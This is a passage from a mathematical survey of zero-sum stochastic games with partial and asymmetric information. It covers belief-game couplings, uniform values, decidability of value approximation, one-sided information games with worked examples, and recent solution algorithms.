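3. If they are farther apart, use the same pair of strategies in both games for one sub-block only, then compare again. By the Doeblin condition, each of the two beliefs ends up within ε of the same b̄ with probability at least δ. With probability at least δ², both do, and they are then within 2ε of each other.

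Step 2 works because, for fixed strategies, the expected payoff from a belief b is the average of the payoffs from the hidden states x, weighted by b(x). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average payoffs from two beliefs therefore differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs, however long play lasts. This avoids the error in Saha's coupling, where the players respond to the signals of two different chains forever and the payoffs need not cancel.

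Step 3 fails ω times in a row with probability at most (1−δ²)^ω, which is less than ε for large enough ω. If the block is also at least 1/ε times as long as ω sub-blocks, the stages spent waiting for the beliefs to meet make up at most about a fraction ε of it. Rounding at the end of a block may separate the beliefs again, but the next block brings them back together. With these choices, the n-stage payoffs in the two games differ by at most 5ε for every n.

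### The order in which the players choose

The coupling leaves one difficulty, which arises with two players but not with one. To use a strategy from the finite game in the true game, player 1 has to simulate the finite game, including player 2's actions there. In the coupling, these actions come from applying player 2's real strategy to a record that never occurred in the true game, so player 1 cannot simulate them without knowing that strategy. But Chatterjee and colleagues claim in their lemma that a single strategy of player 1 works against every strategy of player 2. The construction therefore proves less than they claim.

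It does guarantee that, for any strategy of player 1 in the finite game and any strategy of player 2 in the true game, there are strategies for player 1 in the true game and player 2 in the finite game that make the two games' n-stage payoffs agree to within 5ε. This is enough to prove the theorem in another way.

Let Aₙ be the n-stage value of the finite game and Vₙ that of the true game. Suppose player 1 plays optimally in the finite game and player 2 plays optimally in the true game. The payoff is then at least Aₙ in the finite game and at most Vₙ in the true game, so Vₙ ≥ Aₙ − 5ε. Exchanging the players' roles gives Vₙ ≤ Aₙ + 5ε. Since Aₙ converges as n grows, the upper and lower limits of Vₙ differ by at most 10ε. This holds for every ε, so Vₙ converges. The same coupling, applied to two copies of the true game with different starting beliefs, shows that the limit γ does not depend on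 the starting belief.

The values of Vₙ at two beliefs differ by at most the distance between the beliefs, so the convergence is uniform. Player 1 can therefore choose an n for which Vₙ(b) ≥ γ − ε at every belief b. Player 1 then plays an optimal n-stage strategy, computes the new belief, and repeats from there. In each block of n stages, player 1 earns at least γ − ε on average, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can hold player 1 to at most γ + ε in the same way, so γ is the uniform value. The bound on |Aₙ − Vₙ| also implies that the finite game approximates γ correctly.

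### Optimal strategies in positive games

The strategies from this proof are only ε-optimal, whereas Saha claims optimal strategies that depend only on the current belief. Saha's claim is correct for finite sets of hidden states and signals with strictly positive probabilities. It follows from a bound on the relative values that does not use the faulty coupling.

Let D be the largest difference between the discounted values V_α of any two beliefs. For two beliefs b and b′, let player 1 use a mixed action that is optimal at b, and let player 2 use one that is optimal at b′. By the Shapley equation, V_α(b) − V_α(b′) is at most the difference between today's payoffs at b and b′ under these actions, plus α times the difference between the expected values tomorrow.

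The signals generated under the two beliefs can be coupled so that they agree as often as their probabilities allow. If the signals agree, the updated beliefs are closer, and the same comparison is repeated from them. After k signals that all agree, the distance between the beliefs is at most βᵏ, where β < 1 is the largest Birkhoff coefficient of the matrices. If the signals differ at some stage, the remaining difference in value is at most D.

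The probability that the signals differ at a given stage is at most the distance between the beliefs, so it falls geometrically as long as they keep agreeing. It is also always below 1, because every signal is possible from every state. Hence the signals agree forever with at least some probability π > 0. Until they disagree, the differences in stage payoffs add up to at most a finite number S, the payoff range divided by 1−β. Altogether,

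D ≤ S + (1−π)D, and therefore D ≤ S/π.

Neither S nor π depends on α, so the relative values stay bounded as α tends to 1.

In the noisy example, the stage payoff changes by at most 1 per unit of belief, so S = 1/(1−0.6) = 2.5. The probabilities of a given signal under two beliefs differ by 0.36 times the distance between the beliefs, which gives π ≈ 0.36 and D ≤ 7. The direct argument for this game gave a tighter bound of 0.83, but the new argument works for every positive game.

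By the same estimate, V_α changes between two nearby beliefs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, and this multiple is the same for every α. The functions V_α are therefore equicontinuous, and the Arzelà–Ascoli argument gives a solution of the long-run equation and stationary optimal strategies for both players. The proof also extends to compact sets of states and signals, because a positive continuous density on a compact set lies between two positive bounds.

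It does not extend to the scalar system on the real line, because there the ratio of the transition densities from two states is unbounded and the Birkhoff coefficient is 1. The gap in Saha's coupling therefore remains for that system.

The contraction estimate of Demirci, Kara and Yüksel covers a different set of games. Their factor θ averages over the signals that may arrive, while the Birkhoff coefficient bounds the effect of each signal separately. For the noisy example θ is 1.32, too large to be useful, although the Birkhoff coefficient is 0.6. If instead chance draws a new state at every stage, independently of the past, and the signal reveals it, then θ = 0, as in the naming game. This game is not primitive, because the matrix for each signal has a column of zeros for every state that the signal rules out. It is Doeblin, because the probability of reaching a given state is the same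 from every belief.

### What an algorithm can approximate

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The input to the approximation problem for the long-run value is a game, a threshold t and a margin ε > 0. The algorithm must output whether the value is above t + ε or below t − ε, and either answer counts as correct if the value lies in between.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that this problem is undecidable even for one blind player. A blind player's plan is a sequence of actions, so the problem includes questions about probabilistic automata, which read a sequence of letters and move randomly between states after each one. No single method works for all games, though it may still be possible to find the value of a particular game.

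With a single player, an algorithm can always approximate the value from below. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) proved in *Finite-memory strategies in POMDPs* that a player with partial observation has approximately optimal strategies that use finite memory. An algorithm can list all finite-memory strategies and compute the payoff of each, because fixing one turns the problem into a finite Markov chain. The best payoff found so far is a lower bound that eventually comes as close to the value as desired. But the algorithm gives no matching upper bound, so there is no general way to tell when the lower bound is close.

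In a Doeblin game the finite approximation supplies both bounds. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues takes m and δ for the chosen ε, computes ω and the block length

η = ω · m · ⌈1/ε⌉²,

where ⌈1/ε⌉ is 1/ε rounded up, and then finds the uniform value of the finite game by known methods. The approximation problem is therefore decidable for any class of Doeblin games in which m and δ are computable. Ergodic blind games and primitive games are two such classes, and an algorithm can also check whether a given game belongs to either of them. For the Doeblin condition itself, no one knows whether such a check exists.

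These results settle what is possible in principle, but the finite games are far too large to solve in practice. For the noisy example with ε = 0.01, bringing the beliefs close enough takes m = 11 stages. The record of 11 signals for state 1 has probability at least 0.32¹¹, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, from any starting belief. Taking this number as δ makes ω about 3.5 × 10¹¹ and η about 4 × 10¹⁶. Each state of the finite game would then include a record of up to about 4 × 10¹⁶ stages.

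A much smaller model is enough for this game, because the last ten signals determine the belief to within 0.006, whatever came before, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten signals. The value of a stage changes by at most 1/3 per unit of belief. Averaging the stage value over these sequences, weighted by their long-run probabilities, therefore gives the long-run value to within 0.002.

For positive games in general, the bound on relative values seems to give a simpler algorithm than the finite game. The n-stage value is within D/n of γ, and D has an explicit upper bound, so the value of one long enough finite game approximates γ to any chosen accuracy. In the noisy example, the general bound D ≤ 7 guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with 700 stages, while the bound of 0.83 reduces this to 83 stages.

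### Why the exact value stays out of reach

When the players see the state of a finite game, an algorithm can compute the uniform value exactly. No algorithm can do this for all ergodic blind games, even with one player. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* proves this by reduction from an undecidable problem about probabilistic automata, which asks whether there is a word that leaves a given automaton in an accepting state with probability greater than 1/2.

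An automaton can be turned into a blind one-player game in which the player chooses either a letter or the action "restart" at each stage. After each letter, the state moves as it would in the automaton, except that with a fixed probability q it goes to an extra state and stays there until the next restart. Restart leads back to the automaton's initial state. The payoff is 1/2 for every letter. For restart, it is 1 from an accepting state, 0 from any other state of the automaton and 1/2 from the extra state.

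This game is ergodic. Each letter can lead from every state to the extra state, and restart leads from every state to the same state, so every matrix has a column without zeros.

Suppose that the automaton accepts a certain word of N letters with probability p. A player who repeats this word, followed by restart, earns a long-run average of

1/2 + (1−q)ᴺ (p − 1/2)/(N+1).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when p does, so the value of the game is above 1/2 if some word is accepted with probability above 1/2.

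For the converse, suppose that the value is above 1/2. By the finite-memory theorem, some sequence of actions that eventually repeats itself also gives an average payoff above 1/2. It must contain infinitely many restarts, because otherwise every payoff after the last restart would be 1/2. Cutting the repeating part at the restarts gives finitely many words, and the average payoff over at least one of them must exceed 1/2. By the formula, the automaton accepts that word with probability greater than 1/2. An algorithm that decides whether the value of the game is greater than 1/2 would therefore also decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability greater than 1/2, which is impossible.

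The formula also shows why the value can still be approximated. Long words can raise it above 1/2 only by a tiny amount, so an approximation can ignore them. With q = 0.1, for example, a 50-letter word that the automaton accepts with certainty gives a payoff of only about 0.50005. But an exact answer depends on whether any word, however long, gives more than 1/2.

Ergodic blind games are Doeblin, so the exact problem is undecidable for Doeblin games too. Therefore, no algorithm can turn every Doeblin game into a finite game with a visible state and exactly the same value. Whether the exact problem is decidable for primitive games is open. The undecidability proof does not carry over to them because it uses a restart that leads to a single state, and any matrix product ending with the restart matrix has columns of zeros.

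## When the players observe different things

The belief game works because both players have the same record. In many games each player also has private information, so the players no longer share a belief. Such games can lack a long-run value even when the payoff is the expected limsup of averages, under which every finite game with public signals has a value.

### One private signal each

In a variant of the noisy two-state example, each player receives a private signal instead of a public one. Each signal matches the new state with probability 0.8, and the two signals are independent given the state. If the states were equally likely beforehand and player 1's signal indicates state 1, player 1's belief in state 1 becomes 0.8. Player 2's belief in state 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, and player 1 does not know which. Given player 1's signal, it is 0.8 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 =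 0.68.

Player 1 also has to consider what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, because player 2's action depends on it. If player 2's signal was also for state 1, player 2 thinks there is a probability of 0.68 that player 1's belief in state 1 is 0.8. If it was for state 2, that probability is 0.32. Player 1 therefore expects this probability to be 0.68² + 0.32² on average, or about 0.565. The next level gives 0.523, and after k levels the number is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36ᵏ, which is different at every level.

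After each player has received one signal, all the levels of belief are still determined by a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of the state and the two signals. After n signals, each player has one of 2ⁿ private sequences, and the table has 2 × 4ⁿ entries, about two million for n = 10. If the players see each other's actions, the table also depends on their strategies, because actions may reveal private signals.

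Private information changes the payoffs as well. These are the values of a single stage of the example when the states are equally likely before any signal arrives:

| Who receives a signal | Value of the stage |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.750 |
| Both players, the same public signal | 0.720 |
| Player 2 only | 0.600 |
| Player 1 only | 0.900 |
| Each player, a private signal | 0.667 |

If only one player receives the signal, that player can act on it without the opponent being able to adjust. Player 1 would use it to take the action with the higher matching payoff in the likelier state, and player 2 would use it to avoid that action.

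When both players receive private signals, the long game in this example is easy to solve. Each player can use only the latest signal, taking the first action with probability 2/9 after a signal for state 1 and 7/9 after a signal for state 2. The player then takes the first action with probability 0.8 × 2/9 + 0.2 × 7/9 = 1/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, which are the optimal probabilities for players who see the state. Either player can therefore fix the expected payoff at 2/3 in every stage after the first, whatever the other knows or does, so the long-run value is 2/3.

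This trick works only if signals are correct at least two thirds of the time. With an accuracy of 0.6, a player who uses only the latest signal can take the first action in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so 1/3 is impossible. The players would have to use older signals and each other's past actions, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs would matter again.

### The universal belief space

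The general solution is to keep every level of the players' beliefs. A player's first-order belief is a distribution over hidden states, the second-order belief is a distribution over hidden states and the opponent's first-order beliefs, and so on. Mertens and Zamir studied the space of all consistent hierarchies, called the universal belief space, in 1985. Mertens, Sorin and Zamir make it the basis of their book *Repeated Games*.

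The state of the equivalent game is then a joint probability distribution over the hidden state, player 1's hierarchy and player 2's hierarchy. Neither player observes both hierarchies, but anyone who knows the two strategies can compute how the distribution changes from stage to stage. The n-stage and discounted values satisfy a recursion on these distributions that resembles Shapley's equation.

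The difficulty comes when the discount factor tends to 1. In the belief game, equicontinuity of the discounted values made this step possible. In 1986 Mertens asked whether two information structures (descriptions of what each player knows) that are close give close values in all zero-sum games with bounded payoffs at once. A positive answer would have given equicontinuity for every repeated game.

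*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) shows that cutting off the players' hierarchy of beliefs at some high order does not approximate the value well for all games. The paper defines the distance between two information structures as the largest difference in value over all games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Its counterexample uses a sequence of random signals in which each depends on the one before and the first is correlated with the state. In the nth structure, player 1 sees the first n odd-numbered signals and player 2 the first n even-numbered ones. The players' beliefs up to order n are the same in all structures from the nth on, but there is a fixed ε > 0 such that any two structures are at least ε apart.

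This problem does not arise with public signals, where both players receive the same signal. According to *The Large Space of Information Structures* (2019), public-signal structures and their limits form a compact set, and each structure corresponds to a distribution over shared beliefs. Discounted values are equicontinuous in the value-based distance. So if finitely many small sets can cover the structures that can arise during play, some sequence of the discounted values converges uniformly.

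### A state that only one player sees

The hierarchy of beliefs is short when one player knows everything the other knows. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied the simplest case in the 1960s. Chance draws the state once, player 1 learns it, and both players see all actions. Player 2's belief is then the only state variable needed, because player 1 can always compute it. Let u(b) be the value of the one-stage game in which neither player knows the state and both hold belief b. The long-run value is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. Player 1 can achieve it by choosing a first action that depends on the state, which reveals some information, and revealing nothing more afterwards.

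Renault, in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, extended this in 2006 to a state that keeps changing on its own, as a finite Markov chain that the actions do not affect. Player 1 sees each new state, and player 2 sees only the actions. The game has a uniform value, and player 2 has an optimal strategy. When the chain forgets its starting point, the proof is short:

1. Player 1 plays an optimal N-stage strategy, then ignores the state for a while. During this pause player 2's belief drifts back to the chain's long-run distribution, and player 1 starts again. If N is large, the pause costs almost nothing.
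2. Player 2 plays an optimal N-stage strategy for a start at the long-run distribution, then forgets everything and repeats it. The chain itself has nearly the same distribution at the start of each block.

If the chain can settle in several separate sets of states, player 1 also knows which set it is in, and this information never goes out of date. Renault distinguishes using information from revealing it. Player 1 can freely use information that would soon be worthless to player 2, but has to treat the lasting information as Aumann and Maschler's player does. In *Existence of Optimal Strategies in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, Neyman (2008) proved that both players have optimal strategies, and that this still holds with more general signals about the actions if player 1 has a strategy that reveals nothing.

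### A worked example

These theorems do not give the value in numbers. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2006), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, found the value for a small game that Renault had introduced. The game has two states, which only player 1 sees, and the state stays the same with probability p. Player 1 earns 1 if both players take the first action in state 1 or both take the second action in state 2, and 0 otherwise.

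Since player 2's actions influence neither the state nor what player 2 learns, player 2 can do no better against a known strategy than minimise today's payoff. That leaves a problem with one decision-maker, whose state is player 2's belief b in state 1. Player 1 chooses f₁ and f₂, the probabilities of the first action in states 1 and 2, and the long-run equation is

γ + h(b) = max [ min{ b f₁, (1−b)(1−f₂) } + E h(b′) ],

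where the maximum is over f₁ and f₂, and b′ is player 2's belief after seeing player 1's action and allowing for a possible change of state. The published version of the work, *On a Markov Game with One-Sided Information* (2010), presents it as an application of this average-payoff equation.

For p between 1/2 and 2/3, player 1 should maximise today's payoff among the lotteries that leave player 2 indifferent. Take p = 2/3. If b = 2/3, player 1 always takes the second action in state 2 and tosses a fair coin in state 1. The probability of state 1 together with the first action is then 1/3, as is the probability of state 2 together with the second action. Player 1 therefore earns 1/3 whatever player 2 does. The belief takes only three values:

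| Player 2's belief | Player 1's payoff | Next belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 with probability 1/3, 1/2 with probability 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 with probability 1/3, 1/2 with probability 2/3 |

In the long run the belief is 1/2 in two fifths of the stages and 1/3 or 2/3 in the rest. The average payoff is (2/5)(1/2) + (3/5)(1/3) = 2/5.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same number with a strategy that remembers only player 1's last action and takes the opposite one with probability 4/5. To check this, let the right action be the one that can yield a positive payoff in the current state. Let player 1's position have relative value −3/5 if player 1's last action is the right one now, and 0 otherwise. From a position worth 0, the right action earns 4/5 immediately. With probability 2/3 the state stays the same and the next position is worth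 −3/5, so the total is 4/5 − 2/5 = 2/5. The wrong action gives −1/5. From a position worth −3/5, both actions give −1/5, which equals 2/5 − 3/5. The long-run equation therefore holds with γ = 2/5, and player 1 can do no better against this strategy.

If player 1 ignores the state and tosses a coin, the payoff is 1/4. If player 1 always takes the right action, player 2 learns each state one stage late and holds the payoff to 1/3.

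For p from 1/2 to 2/3, the value is γ = p/(4p−1). For larger p this formula is only an upper bound, because player 2's belief can then stay on the same side of 1/2 for several consecutive stages. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, describe the belief as climbing a ladder and falling back to the bottom rung whenever player 1's action reveals the state. They proved that the same strategy for player 1 remains optimal for p up to 0.719 and is not optimal for some p below 0.733. In that range player 2's optimal strategy uses all of player 1's actions since the state was last revealed, which may be arbitrarily long ago. Hörner and colleagues had found that player 1's strategy is optimal again at p ≈ 0.759, where the value is about 0.348. No formula is known for the value over the whole range of p, even though the game has only two states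 and two actions for each player.

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives a general algorithm for discounted games with two states and very short stages, which computes the limit value in finitely many steps. The algorithm divides player 2's beliefs into intervals. In some intervals, player 1 reveals nothing and the belief drifts towards the chain's long-run distribution. In the others, player 1 uses state-dependent actions to make the belief jump to one end of the interval or the other, because the stage payoff is too low at the beliefs in between.

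If each player privately observes their own Markov chain, the state variable is a pair of beliefs, one about each chain. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) is about the limit of the n-stage values of such games. In that paper, player 1 compares the value of playing without revealing any information with a target function of the two beliefs. When the value is below the target, player 1 reveals information that moves player 2's belief to points where the value is at least the target.

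### Partial information on one or both sides

So far player 2 has learned about the state only from player 1's actions. In Basu and Stettner (2015), *Finite-and infinite-horizon shapley games with nonsymmetric partial observation*, the minimiser also receives a signal that depends on the state, while the maximiser sees both the state and the signal. The maximiser chooses functions that map these observations to actions, and the minimiser knows the functions. The minimiser can therefore work out which states would have led to the observed action, which makes the filter usable again. The filter now depends on the chosen function as well as on the action.

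The solution also depends on the order of moves. Basu and Stettner study two games: in one the minimiser learns the maximiser's action before choosing, and in the other afterwards. For each game they prove that a saddle point exists for finite horizons and for infinite-horizon discounted payoffs. One counterexample shows that the two games can have different finite-horizon values, and another shows that a uniform value need not exist.

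Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, cover a wider class of games over a fixed number of stages. They split each player's information into a common part, which both players know and never forget, and a private part. They define a second game in which each player knows only the common part and picks a prescription, a rule that turns private information into a lottery over actions. The state variable of this second game is a common-information belief, a distribution over the hidden state and both players' private information.

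There is a gap between this game and the original one because updating the common belief requires the prescriptions in use, and in the original game a player cannot see the opponent's. Kartik and Nayyar therefore obtain bounds in general, with the upper value of their dynamic program at most that of the original game and its lower value at least that of the original. If the original game has a value, the program computes it.

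The value exists when one player knows the state and everything the other player knows, even if both players influence the state. The better-informed player then has an optimal strategy that uses only private information and the common belief. The value functions are piecewise linear and convex in that belief, which helps computation. These results are for the total payoff over a finite horizon, and the bounds don't show what happens as the horizon grows.

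### Actions that the opponent cannot see

*On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2001) studies finite games in which each player sees the state but only a random signal about the opponent's action. Such games may have no uniform value, so the paper treats the maxmin and minmax values separately. The maxmin value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, up to any ε, in all sufficiently long games when player 2 can choose a reply to player 1's strategy. The minmax value is the counterpart for player 2.

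The observed state remains the state variable, but the payoff changes. Player 1 cannot tell two lotteries of player 2 apart if they produce the same signals under every action that player 1 takes with probability at least (1−α)/ε. Player 1 takes such an action at least about 1/ε times over the 1/(1−α) stages that matter at discount factor α. Rosenberg and colleagues replace player 1's payoff with the worst one consistent with the signals and solve a Shapley equation with this payoff. Their candidate for the maxmin value is the limit of the solution as α tends to 1 and then ε tends to 0.

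They prove that player 2 can always hold player 1's payoff to this number, and that player 1 can guarantee it if only one state is non-absorbing. A companion paper treats player 1's guarantee in the general case. The maxmin value does not depend on player 2's signals, because player 2 replies to a known strategy and can predict player 1's lotteries from it.

The Big Match shows how the construction works. Suppose player 1 no longer sees whether player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 then learns player 2's action only by stopping, and must stop with probability at least (1−α)/ε per stage for the signals to count. But if player 2 always plays right, stopping at that rate gives a normalised payoff of only about ε/(1+ε) when α is close to 1, and stopping at a higher rate gives less. This payoff tends to 0 as ε tends to 0.

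Gimbert and colleagues reach the same number for the limsup of average payoffs. Whatever strategy player 1 uses, there is a stage after which the probability of a first stop is below ε. If player 2 plays right until that stage and left from then on, player 1 earns at most about ε. Player 2 cannot guarantee less than 1/2, so the game has no value for the limsup, although the n-stage values are all 1/2. In the n-stage game, player 1 can stop with probability 1/(k+1) when k stages are left, which requires knowing the horizon but not player 2's actions. Player 1 cannot use Blackwell and Ferguson's rule for the infinite game, because it depends on how often player 2 has played left and right.

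### Two more games without a limsup value

In a second example of Gimbert and colleagues, neither player sees the state or the other's actions. Each can wait or jump, and the payoff is 0 until play ends. If one player jumps while the other waits, play ends with probability 1/2 and a payoff of 1 to the jumper, and otherwise moves to a state where the other player can jump later to end play with a payoff of 2 to themselves. If both jump at different times, the later jumper therefore wins 1/2 on average. If they jump together, the payoff is 0. A player who never jumps loses 1/2 on average to one who does.

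This game is another form of the earlier game of naming the larger whole number. Player 1 can guarantee no more than −1/2, and player 2 can hold player 1 to no less than 1/2, so the game has no value. Yet by symmetry every n-stage value is 0. The opposite happens in the seven-state game, where the limsup value exists but the n-stage values diverge.

In the remaining example, player 2 has full information and player 1 has none. If player 1 jumps first, play ends at −1/2, and if both jump together, it ends at 0. If player 2 jumps first, the payoff is −1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise player 1 can get 2 by jumping later. Player 1 would like to jump just after player 2 but cannot see when player 2 jumps. Player 1 can guarantee no more than −1/2. Player 2 can keep the payoff at or below −1/6 by jumping at the first stage with probability 1/3 and otherwise never jumping.

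When the horizon is known, player 1 can do as well as −1/6 by jumping at a random time, chosen so that the probability of not having jumped after a fraction t of the game is √(1−t). Every reply of player 2 then gives an average payoff of about −1/6 in a long game. So the n-stage values converge to the number that the better-informed player can guarantee, as Mertens' second conjecture predicts.

*Recursive games* (2015) proves that conjecture for finite games with signals in which the payoff is 0 until play is absorbed and one player is better informed than the other, a class that includes this example. The state variable is the less informed player's probability distribution over the other player's beliefs about the hidden state, so the hierarchy of beliefs stops at the second level.

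Gimbert and colleagues prove that the game has a value for every signal structure when player 1's payoff is the largest stage payoff that ever occurs. The largest payoff in the first n stages can only grow with n. If v is the limit of the n-stage values, the strategies with which player 2 keeps the expected largest payoff in the first n stages at or below v form a compact set that shrinks as n grows. Some strategy lies in all of these sets, and it guarantees player 2 at most v in the infinite game. This argument does not apply to average payoffs, because they can fall as well as rise. Gimbert and colleagues also prove that a uniform value exists for every signal structure if payoffs are zero until absorption and never negative.

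### What current solution methods compute

Recent algorithms for games with private observations use a distribution over complete private records as their state. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, an occupancy state is the joint distribution of the hidden state, both players' private records and the public observations, given the decision rules used so far. Neither player can observe it, because it depends on the opponent's rules. Each player therefore works with an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's past rules. The two sets intersect in the true occupancy state, and the resulting game has the same value and equilibria as the original.

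Occupancy states can be very large. With two hidden states, and two private actions and two private signals for each player, an occupancy state after ten stages has about 2 × 10¹² possible entries, though many may be zero. Choosing both players' decision rules at once also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pure rules grows exponentially with the number of records. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, let the planner choose player 1's rule first and player 2's second, although the players themselves still act simultaneously. The state between the two choices, called the sequential occupancy state, also records player 1's lottery. Each update then splits into two linear programs of polynomial size. To extract strategies, the method keeps a separate private occupancy family for each player.

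Both methods solve games with a fixed finite horizon and discounted payoffs. Their state gains new dimensions at every stage, so there is no fixed space on which to write a long-run equation. Solving longer and longer games would not settle whether the long-run game has a value either. For the game in which the last player to jump wins, a perfect solver would return 0 at every horizon, but neither player has a strategy that guarantees a payoff near 0 in all long games.

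*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) treats average payoffs for systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Each player sees private noisy measurements and keeps one estimate of the state. The strategies are linear in that estimate, which is not optimal in general. To avoid the regress, Guan and colleagues assume that each player expects the opponent's estimate to equal their own. In the two-signal example, player 1 at belief 0.8 would expect player 2 to be at 0.8 as well, when the correct expectation is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. The algorithm alternates between updating the estimates with the strategies fixed and updating the strategies with the estimates fixed. It produces an approximate equilibrium among linear strategies, and Guan and colleagues measure the error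 in numerical experiments.
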